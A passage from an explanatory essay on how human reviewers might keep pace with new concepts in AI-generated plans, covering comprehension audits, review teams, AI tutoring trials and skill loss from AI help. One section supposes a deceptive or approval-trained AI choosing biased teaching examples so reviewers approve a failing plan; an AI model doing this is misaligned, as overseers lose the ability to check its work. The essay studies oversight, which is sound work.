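A team can appoint a generalist to study the boundaries between specialities, as engineering projects use systems engineers. The generalist has to learn enough of every speciality to follow the discussion, so the team again depends on how quickly one person can learn.

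### Groups that judged what no individual could

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assembled a panel of twelve referees, who ran a seminar on the proof and worked on it for about four years. They reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it. The editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote that they had run out of energy.

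According to MacPherson, the referees based their confidence in the whole proof on the many local statements they had checked and found correct. They were right about the theorem, but in 2010 Hales and colleagues published a list of errors in the original proof. In 2014 Hales's team completed a version that a computer could check.

An even larger group of about a hundred mathematicians produced the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, in more than 10,000 pages of articles. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one case rested on an unfinished manuscript. Many mathematicians assumed that a colleague had dealt with this gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with about 1,200 pages of new work.

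Experiments also suggest that groups are bad at pooling what their members know. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that the best candidate stood out only if members combined what they knew, fewer than a quarter chose that candidate. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups were about eight times less likely to find the best answer when information was divided than when every member had all of it. Members spent too much time discussing what everyone already knew.

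Specialist reviewers have an advantage over those students because they know who is responsible for what. In 1995, Stasser and colleagues found that groups shared more of their separate information when members knew each other's areas of expertise.

Groups also do better when someone who has the right answer can prove it to the others. In a 2006 study by Patrick Laughlin and colleagues, groups of three to five people solved code-breaking problems better than the best of the same number of people working alone, though groups of five did no better than groups of three. Review teams are therefore likely to pool their knowledge better when checking mathematics than when checking a factory plan, where a specialist may have a well-founded worry that is hard to prove.

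### Testing what a team understands

A team's approval doesn't show whether its members understood what they approved. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors question staff at AI companies about their own work. The auditors choose a piece of research or development, such as an experiment or a change in how the company trains its models, and prepare without telling the people responsible for it. They then call those people to a meeting at short notice.

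The meeting is like a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

Team members can understand different parts of the work, as long as at least one of them can answer the auditors' questions on each important aspect. Those questions include how the components work together, so someone should understand that too. The auditors can also ask about dependencies on other teams' work, but the proposal doesn't require anyone to understand how the whole company's work fits together.

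If the team fails, it would have to stop developing that work, and the company would have to pause any release that depends on it, until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the company would suspend the whole unit's authority to release and withdraw the affected releases. When an expert on an important system leaves, colleagues who want to continue that person's work would have about two months to regain the lost understanding.

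Bodkin and colleagues illustrate a failure with an invented case. A team leader says that a program for ranking training runs leaves out any run that stops early. The auditor asks to see where this happens, but the program actually fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore rank first, and nobody present knows whether one ever has. The team fails even though people had reviewed every change to the code.

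Auditors would examine only a sample of finished work, so auditing is a weaker safeguard than requiring reviewers to understand every plan in advance. If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

### Evidence that review is declining

Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects to show that people are struggling to keep up. Between early 2024 and June 2026, people continued to review about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but their comments per 1,000 lines of code fell to 46% of the early-2024 level. On changes with signs of AI use, the rate in June 2026 was 36% of the early-2024 level.

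Much of this decline comes from changes getting longer. The study's counts imply that the average reviewed change without signs of AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, from roughly 1.45 to 1.1. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that such figures can't prove people understand less. For example, reviewers might write fewer comments because software now catches trivial mistakes.

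Human review fell more steeply for accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the June 2026 figure was 44%, so part of the drop comes from changes in which projects were in the data.

### Objections to the audits

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' introduction to the company. If the pilot found no gaps in understanding, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were too easy.

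The auditors may also have reasons to be lenient, since they could depend on the company for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by outsiders whom the company doesn't choose, but few people have the necessary expertise. Staff might take the blame for systems they can't really control, so the proposal applies the consequences to the organisation and forbids retaliation against individuals. Competition could still lead companies to weaken the standard.

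Some researchers would let AI systems review each other's work instead. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown such review to be adequate.

Another difficulty is that the proposal doesn't require staff to explain why trained models behave as they do, because nobody in the industry fully understands this. Suppose an AI system designs a better training method that works for reasons no one knows. Staff have to justify the design but may not have to explain why the resulting model is better, so it is unclear whether they could pass without understanding the concept behind the improvement.

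### What a team of ten buys

The tenfold case of the growth model corresponds to ten specialists who never learn the same concept and lose no time to coordination. The table below subtracts four losses in turn, all of them assumed rather than measured.

| Team | Concepts learned a year | Falls behind if needed concepts double every year | Falls behind if they double every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
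| One reviewer | 140 | After 1.8 years | From the start |
| Ten specialists, no losses | 1,400 | After 6.5 years | After 1.5 years |
| A fifth of study time goes to shared concepts | 1,150 | After 6.2 years | After 1.3 years |
| Each colleague also takes up 2% of a reviewer's time | 940 | After 5.8 years | After 1.2 years |
| One year in six also goes to training replacements | 780 | After 5.5 years | After 1.1 years |
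| Half of new concepts also need two specialists to learn them | 520 | After 4.7 years | After 0.8 years |

After these losses, the team learns less than four times as much as one reviewer. It still stays ahead for almost three years longer than one reviewer if the number of needed concepts doubles every year, and for about nine months if the number doubles every four months.

Hiring more people doesn't restore the tenfold gain. Under the same assumptions, a team learns the most with about 25 members, and even then it learns less than six times as much as one reviewer, because each new member takes up more of everyone else's time. Splitting the team into groups that rarely need to talk to each other would raise this limit, but only if the plans can be split the same way.

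Teams help most if the number of needed concepts grows linearly. If AI systems gain 14 points a year on the Epoch index, a team that learns 520 concepts a year and retains them can keep up indefinitely with about 37 new concepts per point, compared with ten for a single reviewer.

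## Teaching reviewers faster and giving them less to learn

A company that gains little from hiring more reviewers can still teach its existing ones faster or reduce the number of new concepts they need. Researchers have tested faster teaching in many trials, some with striking results. Most ways to reduce what reviewers must learn are still proposals.

### Sixteen weeks of training for the US Navy

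The most impressive result comes from the Digital Tutor, a program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) developed to turn new Navy recruits into expert computer technicians. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) describes how the program's developers auditioned specialists and chose 24 who were also good at one-on-one teaching. These tutors taught most of a 16-week course in person, and the developers recorded the sessions and rebuilt the teaching in software. The program set problems on real Navy systems, tracked what each sailor understood and chose the next problem to fill the gaps. It rarely gave a correct answer or a direct hint.

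In 2012 the evaluators compared 12 Digital Tutor graduates with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 respected technicians who averaged 9.6 years of experience. Teams of three worked on faults that technicians on ships had been unable to fix. The Digital Tutor teams solved 104 of the 140 problems they attempted, the experienced teams 52 of 100 and the classroom teams 33 of 87.

The Digital Tutor graduates averaged 272 points on a written test and the classroom graduates averaged 164, a difference of 3.5 standard deviations. Per week of training, the Digital Tutor graduates earned 3.6 times as many points on the written test and 5.9 times as many in troubleshooting. Both ratios assume that the recruits started with no knowledge and that every point took equal effort to earn.

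The groups were small and came from separate courses rather than random assignment. The evaluators tested the graduates at the end of the course, so nobody knows how much they remembered a year later. In a follow-up project, 97 mostly unemployed veterans took an 18-week version. Six months after graduating, all but one of those who wanted a computing job had one, which is encouraging but doesn't measure retention.

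The computer security part of the course went badly. The developers had no suitable human tutor for it, so they taught much of it through lectures. In the security exercise, the Digital Tutor teams scored 44%, about the same as the classroom teams and well below the experienced technicians' 69%. The comparison is rough because each group had only four teams, but it suggests that the program's success depended on having an expert teacher to copy, and no such teacher exists for an idea that an AI system found last month.

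Few later products seem to have built on the program. In *DARPA Digital Tutor*, Matuschak discusses a children's tutor whose makers say they expanded on the research, but he finds it hard to see the connection.

### AI tutors in universities and schools

The best-known trial of a modern AI tutor took place in a Harvard physics course. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave 194 students one lesson with the tutor and another in class, on surface tension and fluid flow. Liang, in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, reports that students learned over twice as much with the tutor. They typically spent about 49 minutes with it, compared with an hour in class, so they learned roughly 2.4 times as much per hour. Students took the test immediately after each lesson.

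This tutor also relied on a teacher's preparation. According to KQED, Kestin gave it the activities and feedback notes he had planned to use in class, and instructed it to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that the researchers recommend such tutors for introducing difficult material and would keep class time for more advanced skills.

Students who use an ordinary chatbot gain much less. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students without AI rose from 31% to 56% on a knowledge test, and those allowed to use AI scored 7 percentage points higher. A week later the difference had shrunk to 4 points, which could be due to chance. Taken at face value, students with AI learned 28%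 more than those without it on the day, and about 20% more after a week. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 in their own same-day test.

Larger trials in schools are hard to convert into a learning rate. In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues found a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations from after-school sessions with a chatbot, but the comparison group had no extra sessions. In Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested chatbots with nearly a thousand secondary-school students practising mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam without it than students who had practised without AI. A version with hints written by teachers largely avoided this harm but did not raise exam scores.

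An AI tutor may add little compared with a good human teacher. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (2026) pools four studies of surgical training with 268 participants. Learners with AI tutoring received slightly higher skill ratings than those with expert instruction, though the certainty of this evidence is low, and they reported more mental effort that didn't help them learn.

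The table applies these gains to the growth model's reviewer, who learns 140 concepts a year.

| Teaching | Gain in learning rate | Concepts a year | Falls behind if needed concepts double every year | Falls behind if they double every four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 140 | After 1.8 years | From the start |
| Ordinary chatbot, tested a week later | 1.2 times | 170 | After 2.3 years | From the start |
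| Harvard tutor, tested the same day | 2.4 times | 340 | After 3.8 years | After 0.4 years |
| Digital Tutor, written test | 3.6 times | 500 | After 4.6 years | After 0.8 years |
| Digital Tutor, troubleshooting | 5.9 times | 820 | After 5.5 years | After 1.1 years |

These figures are probably too high. The estimate of 140 concepts a year already uses data from teaching software with instant feedback, so these figures count part of the advantage over a classroom twice. Most of these trials also tested beginners in subjects that people had taught for years, not specialists learning a machine's new idea. For such specialists, an ordinary chatbot's gain of about a fifth seems a safer guess than the Digital Tutor's, at least until someone repeats the AlphaZero study with an AI tutor and a control group.

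### Choosing which concepts to teach

Reviewers don't have to learn every new concept if a few appear in most plans. Suppose a field has 10,000 new concepts and their use follows the pattern of words in a language, so that the tenth most common appears a tenth as often as the most common. The top 1,000 would then account for about 76% of uses. If concepts occur independently, a reviewer who knew those 1,000 could understand roughly 45% of the plans that need three new concepts, compared with 0.1% for a reviewer who had learned 1,000 at random.

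The advantage shrinks as plans need more concepts, and the same reviewer would understand only about 7% of plans that need ten concepts. Language learners face a similar problem. In 2006 the linguist Paul Nation estimated that the 1,000 most common word families cover about 80% of written English, but that readers need 8,000 to 9,000 to cover 98%.

Frequency alone is also a poor guide, because a concept can be useless without others. If one valuable plan needs concepts A and B and a less valuable one needs only C, a reviewer who learns only A can't review either plan. A reviewer with time for two concepts should learn A and B.

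General concepts are usually the better choice. *What's worth learning if we have AGI?* (Matuschak, 2024) compares learning several recipes with learning to braise, a technique that those recipes share and that a cook can use in other dishes. Matuschak also expects people to need less knowledge, such as programming language syntax, for subtasks with clearly specified inputs and outputs. Reviewers could leave those parts of a plan to automatic checks, although that relaxes the rule that they must have every concept. He warns that people sometimes notice important things during routine work, as when a doctor spots a symptom that nobody was testing for.

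### Familiar words and new ones

An AI system could also rewrite its plan using only ideas the reviewer already has. Any concept that people can define in familiar terms can be replaced by its definition, but this makes the plan longer. If each concept takes five simpler ones to define, and each of those takes five more, three rounds of replacement turn one concept into 125. The reviewer would recognise every item but be unable to hold the whole argument in mind, which is the problem chunks solve.

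Familiar words might not explain why Qc1 beats an immediate attack either, since a reviewer can follow every move without understanding the reason for it. Rewriting therefore seems most promising for plans that are badly presented, like the solutions Kim and Lee's model rewrote, or that combine known ideas in an unfamiliar way.

The 2025 position paper by John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim that argues for new words also describes a way to make them. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers add a new word and adjust only that word's numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until using the word in a prompt produces the behaviour shown in a set of examples. They tried this with one word for the length of an answer and another for variety among answers. Both words let them control the model, but people already understand length and variety, so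 the experiments didn't require anyone to learn a new concept.

In later work, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain such words in ordinary language. They tested each explanation by substituting it for the word in the prompt and checking whether it had the same effect. Some explanations passed even though they made little sense to people, so an explanation that works for a model may teach a reviewer nothing.

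Names seem to help people learn. In 2007 Gary Lupyan and colleagues had people learn which of two kinds of imaginary alien to approach and which to avoid. Those who also got a nonsense name for each kind learned faster, although the names carried no extra information. A name would also let reviewers discuss a concept with colleagues.

### Finding out what the reviewer lacks

In their essay on agentic interpretability, Been Kim and colleagues propose that a language model should work out what its user knows and adapt its explanations over a long conversation. If a plan uses 30 concepts and the reviewer already knows 27, the model should teach only the other three. The user in turn forms a better picture of how the model reasons and can ask about whatever still seems strange.

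The Digital Tutor did a simpler version of this by using each sailor's mistakes to choose the next problem. Fletcher and Morrison cite earlier research in which letting learners move quickly through familiar material cut training time by up to a third, equivalent to learning 1.5 times as fast. The growth model already includes only the concepts reviewers lack, so a good diagnosis spares them unnecessary lessons but doesn't reduce the number they need. Kim and colleagues proposed the full version in an essay, and it remains untested on superhuman concepts.

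### When AI help replaces learning

An AI system that can explain an unfamiliar idea can usually also do the task that requires it, and people who let it do the task may learn less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors. The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The group with AI did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

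A reviewer of AI-written code needs these skills. If the quiz measures how much the developers learned, AI help cut their uptake by about a quarter, which would reduce 140 concepts a year to about 105. However, the tasks tested speed, and a company training reviewers would not tell them to finish as quickly as possible.

How the developers used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. Those who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, and those who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. Developers who handed over the whole task averaged 39%, and those who relied on it to fix their errors averaged 24% and were the slowest. Each group had only a few people, and they chose their own approach, so the higher scores may partly reflect better developers.

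Contractor and Reyes saw a similar split. Students who had the AI write for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later when they wrote unaided. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked for it did worse after it was withdrawn, possibly because people who were already struggling asked more often.

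Experts may be at less risk. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Signs of AI use during practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to two elite student competitions. This is probably because the elite contestants, who must compete without AI, use it to support their practice rather than replace it.

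Experience doesn't guarantee protection, though. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help experienced doctors spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between patients could explain some of the drop.

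A small drop in retention can cancel the benefit of faster teaching. If an AI tutor raises uptake from 140 concepts a year to 175, but heavy use of AI lowers yearly retention from 70% to 60%, the number of concepts the reviewer knows levels off near 440 instead of 470.

A company might not notice if its reviewers aren't learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that existing data are much better at showing how people use the abilities they have than whether they are forming new ones. A manager can easily see that reviewers approve more plans per day with AI, but has to take the AI away to see what they have learned.

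### Confidence and influence

Reviewers can't reliably judge their own understanding, so a reviewer's statement that they now understand a plan is weak evidence that they do. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write down how the devices work. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students with AI learned more than the others but didn't rate their knowledge any higher.

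The problem is more serious when the system that wrote the plan also teaches the concept behind it. Suppose AlphaZero taught its queen sacrifice using only positions with the black pawn on h6. A reviewer could solve every exercise and still approve the sacrifice with the pawn on h7, where the sacrifice loses. A deceptive system might choose such examples deliberately, but an honest system could also learn to choose them if it were trained to get its plans approved.

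People also absorb opinions from systems that aren't openly persuasive. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers in a later survey shifted the same way.

Shi and colleagues provide evidence closer to oversight, where a reviewer who shares the planner's mistakes is of little use as a check. On questions that an AI model got wrong, unaided committees of people were right 36.7% of the time, while committees that saw three suggested answers from the model were right 20.6% of the time. A second kind of help was associated with a similar drop. On one set of questions about dishonest AI, when the model's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one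 only 11% of the time. The groups weren't randomised, and the model was advising people instead of teaching them.

Kim and colleagues accept that agentic interpretability is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with a model that may be deceptive. The method depends on a model that is trying to help the user understand.

### Tests and teachers the system doesn't control

Tests that people take without AI help would catch most false confidence. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which staff have to explain their work without AI analysis. An examiner could also test a single concept on new cases. Someone other than the system under review should supply these cases, including some where the concept seems to apply but doesn't, like the sacrifice with the pawn on h7.

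Such tests need supervision. In Contractor and Reyes's first session, students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the test's rules. Leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the measured gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations.

An independent teacher could reduce the risk of biased lessons. Another AI system is the cheapest choice, but Shi and colleagues found that two models from different companies tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between the errors of a model and those of a committee of people. A human teacher would be more independent, but the first one would have to learn the concept from an AI system. Reviewers could also learn general concepts before they see any plan that uses them, which would give a system less chance to tailor the lesson to get a particular plan approved.

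To prevent skills from fading, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. The Digital Tutor also helps prevent this by rarely giving answers, which leaves learners to work them out themselves. Both methods take time. If unaided practice and testing take up a fifth of a reviewer's study hours, they cancel the gain from an ordinary chatbot and reduce the Harvard tutor's gain from 2.4 times to about 1.9 times.

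### Gains that grow as AI improves

Faster teaching can be combined with a larger team. If the team of ten that learns 520 concepts a year also had the Harvard tutor's advantage, it would learn about 1,250. The team would then fall behind after 6.3 years instead of 4.7 if the number of needed concepts doubles every year, or after 1.4 years instead of 0.8 if it doubles every four months.

A teaching method that kept improving would do more. Suppose that each year the number of needed concepts doubles and AI tutors halve the time it takes to learn one. In the model, a reviewer who starts out learning 140 concepts a year would never fall behind. But after ten years they would have to learn each concept in 25 seconds. If nobody can learn a concept properly in less than ten minutes, uptake stops rising at 6,000 concepts a year, and the reviewer falls behind after about 7.9 years, which is still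 much better than 1.8.

There is little sign so far that teaching is improving at anything like that pace. The largest gain in these trials came from a program finished in 2012, long before modern language models. The trials differ too much to show a trend, and the chatbot that Contractor and Reyes supplied was GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Better AI could shorten the preparation. The Digital Tutor needed 24 expert tutors, and about three years passed between the first human-taught lessons and the final test. Many of an AI system's concepts would be out of date by then. A system that could write a good course in a day would remove that delay, although people would still need time to study the course.

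Rewriting plans in familiar terms has more room to improve than teaching does, because human learning speed doesn't limit it. If the number of needed concepts doubles every year while the share of them that AI can't put into familiar terms halves, reviewers must learn about 69 concepts a year, and one reviewer can keep up indefinitely. If both changes happen every four months instead, the number stays at 208 a year, which a reviewer with the Harvard tutor's advantage could manage. Even with yearly doubling, AI would have to make about 97% of new concepts unnecessary within five years, without making the plans too long to follow or much less effective.

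No study has measured that share, let alone how it changes from one generation of AI to the next. Reviewers would also have to trust the rewriting. As AI systems get better at making plans sound familiar, reviewers may find it harder to notice when the familiar version leaves out the reason a plan could fail.
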